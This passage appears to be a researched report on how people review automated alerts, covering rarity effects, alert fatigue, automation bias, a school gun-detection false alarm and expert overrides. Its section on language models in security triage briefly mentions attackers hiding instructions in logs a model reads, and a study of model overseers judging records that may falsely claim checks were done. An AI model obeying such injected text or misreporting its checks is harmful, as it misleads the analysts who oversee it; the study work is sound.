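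The average effect of rarity on d′ was g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so on average rarity did not reliably reduce people's ability to tell targets from other things. It could still do so in particular tasks, because Caruso and colleagues predict that the effect in a new study would fall between −0.66 and 0.92. Their predicted range for the criterion, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely on the conservative side.

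The criterion shift was larger by 0.97 when people learned after every trial whether they had been right (interval on the coefficient, −1.86 to −0.08). Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are from a long run of messages confirming their "absent" answers. Without feedback, people may take a long run of "absent" answers as a sign that they are overlooking something. In some sorting tasks without feedback, they start to call more things targets as targets become rare. Feedback summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication.

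Larger differences in prevalence were also associated with larger shifts, with an increase of 0.054 for each percentage point. Expertise, time limits and the type of picture had no reliable effect, although there were too few comparisons to judge searches for simple shapes.

Only two of the 24 tests, those for feedback and the prevalence gap, were significant, and about one would be by chance alone. The feedback result is more trustworthy than that count suggests, because the researchers predicted it and several direct experiments found effects in the same direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

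The results also show signs of publication bias. Smaller, less precise studies reported larger criterion shifts, as would happen if small studies with weak results tended to go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to real differences between studies, and argue that missing results would be unlikely to overturn an effect this large. Their argument reasonably supports the direction of the effect, but the average of −1.80 may still overstate its size. The analysis also omits more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria, because the publications did not report enough data.

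Prevalence was between 2% and 5% in most of the low-prevalence conditions. Cancer appears in about 0.3% of screening mammograms, and many of the dangers that automated systems are meant to detect are even rarer.

### Professionals

Mammography provides the best test in a real workplace of whether experience protects people from the effect. Evans and colleagues took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious patient details, and slipped them into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

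The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the session where half the cases were cancers. All six readers in that session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False positives were 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

In signal detection theory, those rates correspond to a criterion of −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in normal work, and a d′ of about 1.8 and 1.4, respectively. The radiologists may therefore have been less accurate as well as more cautious in normal work, but 100 cases are too few to establish the drop in accuracy.

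The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their answers, which could have made them readier to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. They could not separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of knowing it was a study, because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer. Wolfe suggests low prevalence may account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening, which is a rough inference from this one comparison. He also points to similar results among staff who read cervical smear tests.

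*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that airport screeners also missed more threats and raised fewer false alarms when threats were rare. The screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags, with many threats only in the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, so short bursts of practice with many threats might help. The screeners had only just finished training, so the study could not show how years of checkpoint work affect performance.

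Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested people with longer careers. Participants judged whether the face on an identity document belonged to the person shown beside it, and 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were fake. The first experiment had 54 untrained people and 24 professionals. The second had 704 people, including bouncers, bartenders, police officers and border staff, and used a video of the person turning their head instead of a photograph.

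Both groups accepted more fakes when fakes were rare. The researchers thought bar staff might do better than other security staff because they probably see more fakes at work, but their results followed largely the same pattern. The professionals came from an online panel and reported their own jobs, and their mistakes in the on-screen task had no consequences for them. The study therefore shows more about the limits of experience than about how professionals behave at a door.

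The criterion did not reliably differ between the 10% and 50% conditions in the first experiment, but it did in the much larger second one. In both experiments d′ also fell when fakes were rare, contrary to the average result for visual search. Part of that fall may come from how d′ is calculated. Each person in the 10% condition saw only ten fakes, and researchers have to adjust perfect scores first. The adjustment lowers a score based on ten trials more than one based on fifty.

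### Ultra-rare targets

Laboratories have trouble testing very low target rates, because a volunteer would have to check thousands of pictures to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, avoided this problem by using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in baggage. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

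Players are not trained screeners, and they had less chance to learn what a very rare item looked like. Some of their misses may therefore come from unfamiliarity rather than a strict criterion. Real reviewers have the same problem, since few of them have seen many real attacks.

Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed a logarithmic curve, with each tenfold drop in frequency reducing it by about the same amount. The straight line in the meta-analysis instead predicts little change between 1% and 0.01%, because that drop widens the gap from a 50% condition by only one percentage point, which would add about 0.05 to a shift of 1.80. The straight line fits the range laboratories have tested, but it is a poor guide below 1%, where the game data suggest performance can be much worse.

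### From searching to reviewing alerts

The detector removes most harmless cases before a reviewer sees the alert queue, so the prevalence a reviewer experiences is the precision of the alerts. In the example of a million cases, this was about 1%. The sepsis model's alerts at Michigan had a precision of 12%, which is within the range of prevalences in the laboratory studies. At the Illinois computing centre, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, so successful attacks were rarer among the alerts than even the ultra-rare items were in the phone game.

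In the example of a million cases, the reviewer dismissed ten of the 99 real events that were flagged. If rarity raised that reviewer's criterion by 0.9, the reviewer would dismiss about 35 of them. Wrong confirmations would fall from 500 to about 55, so more than half of the confirmed alerts would be real, and the organisation might well think that its reviewer had improved.

Reviewers could then confirm more real events under a stricter alert threshold, even though it flags fewer of them. The original threshold flagged 99 real events at 1% precision, while a threshold that flagged only the top 0.1% of cases caught 94 at 9% precision. If reviewers missed 30% of real events in the first queue and 16% in the second, roughly as the volunteers did at 1% and 10%, they would confirm 69 events in the first and 79 in the second. The cost rule for setting a threshold leaves this out because it treats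 the reviewer's performance as fixed. These miss rates come from people looking for tools in pictures, so the calculation shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

Alert review also differs from search in ways that could weaken the effect. Many alerts point to the suspicious object, so the reviewer has little to search for and less chance to quit early. Checking an identity document is similar because there is only one pair of faces to compare. Weatherford and colleagues report that earlier studies of that task found no sign of early quitting. People still accepted more fakes when fakes were rare. When an alert refers to a long conversation or a day of network logs, the reviewer does have to search and can stop too soon.

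Feedback in an alert queue is usually one-sided, because reviewers hear about wrong confirmations far more often than wrong dismissals. The meta-analysis compared feedback after every trial, after each block and not at all, so it cannot show what happens when people learn mainly about their false alarms. Such feedback could plausibly lead reviewers to adopt a stricter criterion for confirming alerts, because most of the mistakes they hear about are ones a stricter criterion would have prevented.

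Evans and colleagues proposed an experiment that would more closely resemble reviewing an alert queue. They suggested adding known cancer cases to those of patients called back for a second examination, where cancer is much more common than in first-round screening, and comparing the miss rates at the two stages.

Even a queue with high precision can contain kinds of danger that reviewers almost never see. In the mixed search for tools, people missed about half of the rarest kind even though they regularly found other tools. If reviewers missed half of a kind of attack that makes up 1% of real events, their overall hit rate would fall by only about half a percentage point. To notice, the organisation would have to measure the hit rate separately for each kind of danger.

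## Why reviewers dismiss alerts or accept wrong ones

Reviewers also make mistakes because they trust the detector too little or too much. Those who trust it too little dismiss alerts after barely looking at them, while those who trust it too much confirm alerts that other evidence contradicts, or stop looking for dangers that the detector has not flagged. The same reviewer can make both kinds of mistake in one shift, dismissing most alerts but assuming that unflagged cases are safe.

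### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond to fewer alarms or respond more slowly. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, it can stop people from searching at all.

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, distinguished two ways of trusting a warning system: compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, and reliance, which is relaxing when none does. A school security officer complies by walking to the hallway after a gun alert, and relies on the system by no longer glancing at the camera feeds because it is quiet. In principle, false alarms reduce compliance because they make alerts less credible, and missed events reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring.

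False alarms can reduce both compliance (responding when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when none does). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid that tended to miss failures appeared to reduce only reliance. An aid that tended to raise false alarms reduced both, and it hurt overall performance more than the aid that missed failures.

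How far compliance falls seems to depend on precision, the share of alarms that are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

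Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Matching is much worse when a miss does far more harm than a needless review. In the earlier example of a million cases, 1% of the alerts were real. A reviewer who opened a random 1% of the 10,098 alerts would look at about 101 and find about one of the 99 real events. If a missed event is 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, the reviewer should open every alert.

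People who have evidence besides the alert can do better than this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts about possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded later. Controllers could see the traffic on their own screens and had often started to redirect the aircraft before the alert came, so they did not have to judge an alert only by how often earlier ones had been true. A far larger share of their alerts was true than in most of the queues described so far, so the study does not show that the same people would cope if only 1% of alerts were true.

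### Dismissal rates in medicine

Hospital software warns staff about possible harm from a medication order and records whether they go ahead anyway. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026) reports 850,672 medication alerts at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, in 2023. Staff overrode 98% of them, or all but about 47 of the about 2,330 alerts a day. Pharmacists saw the largest share of alerts, followed by medical residents and attending physicians.

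The count was a side result of a study that tested whether the hospital's records were good enough for research. Schneider and colleagues looked for 65 of the overridden alerts in patients' charts and found 57, so the records are fairly reliable.

The Hamilton figure is slightly above the range of 49% to 96% from a 2006 review that *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites. It is not unusually high, though, since clinicians in the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

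An override rate of 98% cannot by itself show which overrides were right, because it could come from staff who correctly reject useless alerts or from exhausted staff who click through everything. Many of the alerts may deserve little attention. Schneider and colleagues note that many warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm rest on theoretical or very low-quality data.

### What alert fatigue might be

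People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and useless alerts crowd out useful ones. In desensitisation, people respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it many times. An organisation could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

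Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The records included 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the rate could hardly fall further, so the reminders are the better test.

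If overload causes overrides, clinicians who have more work, sicker patients or more repetitive alerts should accept fewer reminders. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure. A reminder counts as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year.

| Measure | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median | By clinicians below the median |
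|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Other illnesses per patient | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

The amount of work had no clear effect on acceptance of reminders. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower rate. The link between acceptance and patients' illnesses narrowly missed statistical significance after the same adjustment.

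A 30% fall in the acceptance rate with each extra reminder is large enough that adding reminders can reduce the number accepted. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14% and the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. With a fifth, the clinician would accept 0.49. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the fall, which an observational comparison between clinicians can't establish.

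Part of the link with repeats could arise because ignoring a reminder leads to more of them. The patient still needs the vaccine, so the reminder may come up again at the next visit. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of later repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. The pattern fits both clinicians who dismiss repeats because they have already decided and clinicians who are tired of them.

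To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders from their launch. If the clinicians were getting used to the reminders, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only the flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern. The researchers think its acceptance fell because, later in the season, more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

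Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinics had also used the same record software since 2003, so clinicians may have stopped paying attention to pop-up reminders long before the new ones arrived. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

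The evidence for overload is mixed too. The 2006 review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that people overrode. In a paediatric hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Relief from overload could explain the drop, but so could the removal of those alerts, without any change in anyone's attention. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital retires 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. A falling override rate after a clean-up is therefore weak evidence that people have started to read the remaining alerts.

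Reducing the number of alerts that arrive together and the share that repeat old information looks more promising than reducing general workload. Removing repeats is also fairly safe if nothing important about the patient has changed since the last alert.

### Accepting wrong output

Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the lack of an alert, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

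*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment with a simulated flight. All participants had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among participants without it. Some participants also followed the aid's recommendations when these contradicted their training and instruments.

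A shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025 shows that the lack of an alert can be a poor reason to relax. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the school's gun detection system was running, but the attacker did not show the pistol in view of the cameras it was checking. Undark's account does not suggest that staff had relaxed because of the system, but anyone who had taken the lack of an alert to mean that nobody had a gun would have made an error of omission.

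Most experiments on experts have studied commission, or accepting wrong advice, and most have been in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. The doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group only correct advice and planted errors in the other group's advice on three cases.

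The doctors scored 84.9% on average with correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. The training did not fully protect them. The trial had no group working without advice, so it shows how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

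Experts who make up their own minds first may be harder to mislead. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice at a rate of 7%, though the advice improved their performance overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them more severe. The two studies used very different tasks, so judging first is only one possible reason for the smaller effect.

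Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong automated ratings, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of cases right when the ratings were correct, but with wrong ratings the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

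In all three medical experiments, the advice was right at least about half the time, and participants had good reason to take it seriously. Reviewers of rare-event alerts, by contrast, know that the typical alert is false. The experiments therefore apply best to systems that people have come to regard as accurate, and to queues from which a filter has already removed many false alerts.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles

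On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, a gun detection company, reported a suspected rifle that turned out to be a clarinet. According to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025), the student was wearing camouflage and, in the words of the police report, holding the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

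ZeroEyes' software sends images of suspected guns to analysts, who are supposed to confirm an alert before anyone notifies the school or the police. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, infers that this check "apparently failed". But ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, in a report listed by the AI Incident Database, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school". He said it was better to send the police than not.

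An analyst could have confirmed the alert for several reasons. The clarinet may have looked like a rifle. The analyst may have had doubts but decided that missing a gunman would be much worse than a false alarm, which is a liberal criterion and fits Alaimo's defence. Or the analyst may have trusted the software over what the image showed, which would be automation bias. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened. They omit who the analyst was, how long the check took, what the analyst saw besides the flagged image, and how many harmless images the analyst had already dismissed that day.

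The company's general procedure leaves analysts little room for independent judgement. A spokesperson told Undark that analysts do not see a live feed and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. Analysts therefore first see a student after the software has already flagged that student as armed, and they cannot notice a gun that the software misses. ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026) advertises that confirmed alerts go out "as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds from detection". That is a marketing claim about the fastest cases, and the Florida check may have taken longer.

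VOLT, a competitor, gives its reviewers slightly more context. They see a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, according to Education Week (2025), though VOLT's chief executive still calls their judgment a "split-second decision". Seeing the person move might be enough to show that they are carrying an instrument.

The flagged image contained some sign of the mistake. Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* reprints the opening of The Washington Post's report. An officer searched the school and could not find the suspect. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. They had more time than an analyst who aims to review an alert within seconds, and the failed search may have given them a reason to doubt the alert. Their second look suggests that a slower check might have caught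 the error, but it does not prove that the analyst should have.

One case is also not enough to estimate how often the check fails. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that count excludes the harmless objects its analysts confirmed as guns and the guns they dismissed. Jacobs reports that the company has released little accuracy data, and that the school district, which pays $250,000 for the service, would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

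### Language models in front of the queue

Security teams can also put a language model between the detector and the human reviewer. The model might explain an alert, rank it, gather related records or recommend dismissal. If this works, reviewers see fewer and better alerts, which should reduce the cry-wolf effect. But the model is another system that reviewers may trust too much or too little.

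There is little evidence from real workplaces so far. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening security alerts and found nine with evidence from real operations, including only two of the 20 on generative AI. In one of these two, Microsoft ran a trial of its own product with 149 novice analysts, who worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. The trial was unblinded and has not been independently replicated. The other followed 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They mostly used it to understand commands and to write or edit text, and the study did not measure whether their investigations improved.

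Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions on important security alerts. They warn that analysts who cannot see why a system suppressed or escalated an alert may accept or reject its decision without examining it. Attackers can also hide instructions to the model in log entries or documents it reads, and few of the studies tested systems against an adversary who adapts to them. A filter that learns from analysts' past decisions may also learn to suppress real attacks if tired analysts dismissed similar ones.

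Checking the model's work also takes time. Ndichu and colleagues propose a measure called net investigation velocity:

velocity = T_manual / (T_infer + T_verify + T_switch + T_residual)

Velocity is the time an investigation takes without the model divided by the time it takes with the model. The time with the model includes waiting for its answer, verifying the answer, switching between tools and doing the remaining work. For example, an investigation might take ten minutes by hand. With the model, it might take one minute to get the answer, four to verify it, one to switch tools and two to do the rest, for a total of eight minutes and a velocity of 1.25. If verification takes seven minutes instead, velocity falls to 0.91 and the model slows the analyst down. If the analyst skips verification, velocity rises to 2.5. A manager who rewards speed alone would therefore reward analysts who accept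 the model's answers unchecked.

Organisations can have a second model check the first, but the second model will have its own criterion for accepting an answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that criterion when the first model supplies a written record of how it reached its answer. The record may say, for example, that the model checked each requirement against the evidence, even if it did not. A detailed record might make the second model too ready to accept the answer, or might give it more claims to doubt.

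The researchers used 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as price, food and service. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke exactly one requirement. Five models acted as overseers, accepting or rejecting each recommendation. They could always see the customer review that exposed any error. The researchers varied only how detailed the record was and whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. They analysed 4,551 decisions.

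The overseers became more likely to reject recommendations, both correct and flawed. Without labels on the reviews, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations when they had no record and 60% when they had a detailed one, averaged over the five models. The share of flawed recommendations they accepted fell from 1.4% to zero. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, so they needed less evidence to reject, while d′, which measures how well they distinguished correct recommendations from flawed ones, rose only from 2.42 to 2.66.

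The size of the change depended heavily on the model. With the most elaborate record, which also included a claim that the requirement broken in the flawed cases had been rechecked, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically reliable. Qwen's stated confidence was almost the same when it was wrong as when it was right, so a person could not have used that confidence to find the mistakes.

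Labelling the reviews cut Qwen's false alarms with the most elaborate record from 96% to 65%, and two other open-weight models also improved by more than 20 points. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for wrong rejections were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. The labels eliminated that complaint. Even with labels, the three open-weight models raised more false alarms as the record became more detailed.

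Chen and colleagues calculate that, assuming half the recommendations are flawed, a detailed record is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Of the 10,098 alerts from the million cases, 99 were real. If a model with the same error rates screened those alerts, with the detailed record it would catch about 1.4 more real events and send people about 2,100 more harmless cases. A miss would then have to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm for the record to be worthwhile. A model that sends people 60% of the harmless cases also does little to reduce the number of alerts they must review.

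The experiment did not include human overseers or rare events, and the errors were never hidden. It shows that a persuasive record did not make these models ignore evidence in front of them. A record might still mislead an overseer that had to look for the evidence itself, as a reviewer investigating an intrusion usually does.

### Which error dominates

The precision of the alerts, meaning the share that are real, sets the odds a reviewer starts from. At 1% precision, the odds are 99 to 1 against an alert being real, so the reviewer's own evidence must favour danger by more than 99 to 1 before the alert is more likely real than not. At 90% precision, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour, and the evidence must point the other way by more than 9 to 1 before the alert is more likely false. A reviewer who hardly looks at the evidence will mostly dismiss alerts at 1% precision and mostly confirm them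 at 90%, and will usually be right either way, which makes both habits hard to notice from the reviewer's record.

Reviewers' decisions can depend more on the consequences they face than on the alerts' precision. Overriding a drug alert usually takes a click or two, while accepting it may mean changing the order. Someone checking gun images faces the opposite incentives. If an analyst dismisses a real gun, people could die and the analyst could be fired, while most of the harm from a wrong confirmation falls on the students and the police. The analyst may therefore confirm doubtful images even if most alerts are false and the analyst doesn't consider the software especially accurate.

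Reviewers also need evidence besides the alert, and time to use it. Air traffic controllers could see the aircraft, and the pathologists had made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. An analyst with one image and a few seconds has little to go on except the alert and a belief about how reliable such alerts are, so the quality of the decision depends mostly on whether that belief is correct.

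Rarity can also lead reviewers to make errors of omission, because it makes the absence of an alert seem trustworthy even when the detector is mediocre. In the example of a million cases, even if the detector missed half the real events, fewer than one in every 19,000 unflagged cases would be a real event. Reviewers would almost never see a reason to rely less on the absence of an alert. A queue full of false alarms can therefore lead people to dismiss real alerts while they also overlook real events that the detector missed. A stricter alert threshold would make the alerts more believable but leave more real events unflagged.

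## When expert judgement overrides the alert

An override is a reviewer's decision against the system's output. Reviewers override downward when they dismiss an alert, and upward when they treat an unflagged or low-scored case as dangerous. Hospital staff override nearly all medication alerts, but that doesn't show whether they have information that the system lacks. Psychologists began studying this question in the 1950s, when the systems were short formulas for predicting how patients and prisoners would behave.

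### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the dispute in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A statistical prediction starts from how often something happened among similar people, while a clinical prediction starts from the details of one person. Meehl quoted Gordon Allport, a defender of the clinical approach, who thought it a fatal error to conclude from an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending.

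Meehl thought formulas usually predicted at least as well as experts, but he described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the expert knows that he has just broken his leg. He will almost certainly stay home, and broken legs are too rare for the formula to have a variable for them.

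Most of what a reviewer notices about a case is much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose an alert has a 20% chance of being real, and missing a real event is so much worse than acting on a false alarm that any chance above 1% justifies acting. To justify dismissing the alert, the reviewer's evidence must lower the odds that it is real from 1:4 to 1:99, which means the evidence must be about 25 times more likely in a harmless case than in a real one. Seeing that a suspected rifle has keys and a mouthpiece would probably meet that standard, but thinking that the student holding it looks relaxed would not.

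Experts too often decide that a case is an exception to the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when experts are free to depart from a formula's result, they make more wrong changes than right ones. Every case has something unusual about it, so an expert can nearly always find a reason why the rule does not apply.

More recent research still favours formulas over experts working alone. A preregistered meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2025), described by Palo Alto University, found that structured tools for assessing the risk of offending predict better than unstructured judgement. But *Risk Assessment Overrides* notes that overriding a score differs from relying on judgement alone, because the reviewer has seen the score and can accept it in most cases. An expert who would predict less accurately than the formula over 1,000 cases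 might still improve the results by overriding it only in ten cases where it is wrong.

### How to test an override

The share of overrides that turn out to be right is a nearly useless measure when events are rare. In the example of a million cases, a reviewer who dismissed alerts at random would be right 99% of the time. The reviewer in the example dismissed about 9,509 alerts, and about 99.9% of those dismissals were right. That share is only slightly higher, but this reviewer caught 89 of the real events, while one who dismissed as many alerts at random would have caught about six.

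A better test compares cases that had the same score. If reviewers add information, the cases they raise should turn out to be real more often than the cases they leave alone, and the alerts they dismiss should turn out to be real less often than the alerts they accept. Writing P(real | …, s) for the share of real events in a group of cases with score s, the test is:

upward: P(real | raised, s) > P(real | left alone, s)

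downward: P(real | dismissed, s) < P(real | accepted, s)

Overridden cases have to be compared with cases that had the same score but were not overridden, because reviewers override some scores more often than others. If doctors mostly admit patients whose scores are just below the cut-off, those patients will do worse than the others below it, even if the doctors have no insight beyond the score.

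Reviewers who pass the test have better information than the detector, but they can still make decisions worse by requiring too much evidence before accepting an alert. Suppose 20% of the alerts at some score are real, and a reviewer dismisses half of the alerts at that score. If 5% of the dismissed alerts and 35% of the accepted ones are real, the reviewer is clearly better than chance at telling real alerts from false ones. But if the threshold for acting on an alert is a 1% chance that it is real, the reviewer should have accepted the dismissed alerts too.

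### Outcomes that nobody sees

The test requires the outcomes of overridden cases, which are often unknown. A bail judge, for example, learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only by releasing that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases have an outcome, or label, in the data.

The choice of measure can make the same reviewer look skilled or unskilled. Suppose 1,000 alerts have the same score and 100 of them are real. A reviewer with no insight who acts on 500 and dismisses the rest will, on average, have 50 real events in each half. That reviewer is right about 90% of the dismissed alerts but only 10% of the alerts acted on.

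| What the records capture | Real events among the 500 acted on | Real events among the 500 dismissed | How the reviewer looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every real event | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) | No better than chance |
| All those acted on, but only 20 of those dismissed | 50 (10%) | 20 (4%) | Skilled |
| Only harm that occurs, after action prevents 40 cases of it | 10 (2%) | 50 (10%) | Worse than chance |

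In the middle row, investigators look closely at every case the reviewer escalates, but they learn about a dismissed case only if something goes badly wrong. In the last row, the response works, so the attacks or deaths that would have proved the reviewer right never happen. Many alert systems have both problems, and the two errors don't reliably cancel out.

Researchers have found a few ways around this. They can ask independent experts to judge every case, whatever the reviewer decided. If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, they can compare reviewers who dismiss far more cases with those who dismiss fewer. Occasionally a system malfunctions, and researchers can see how people respond to its wrong scores.

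### Raising the risk

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania had such a fault in its software for child welfare calls. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely each child in a report is to be removed from home and how likely the child is to be reported again. It turns both estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

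For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the records that the tool used, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

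Screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards their choices matched its scores more closely. Among reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also investigated many reports that the tool had scored too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Some reports should have carried the mandatory label but had a removal score more than 12 points too low. Screeners investigated these as often as reports that did carry the label. Social workers who visited the families seemed to agree with the screeners. In the 11 to 15 range, the social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was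 too low, compared with 15% of the others.

This is good evidence that people can correct a broken score, but the conditions were favourable. Screeners had the call and the original records, so they could see the family history that the software had replaced with zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well. The researchers measured screeners' decisions mostly against the corrected score, so the study shows that screeners could partly undo a fault in the data, but not that they could outperform the tool when it worked properly.

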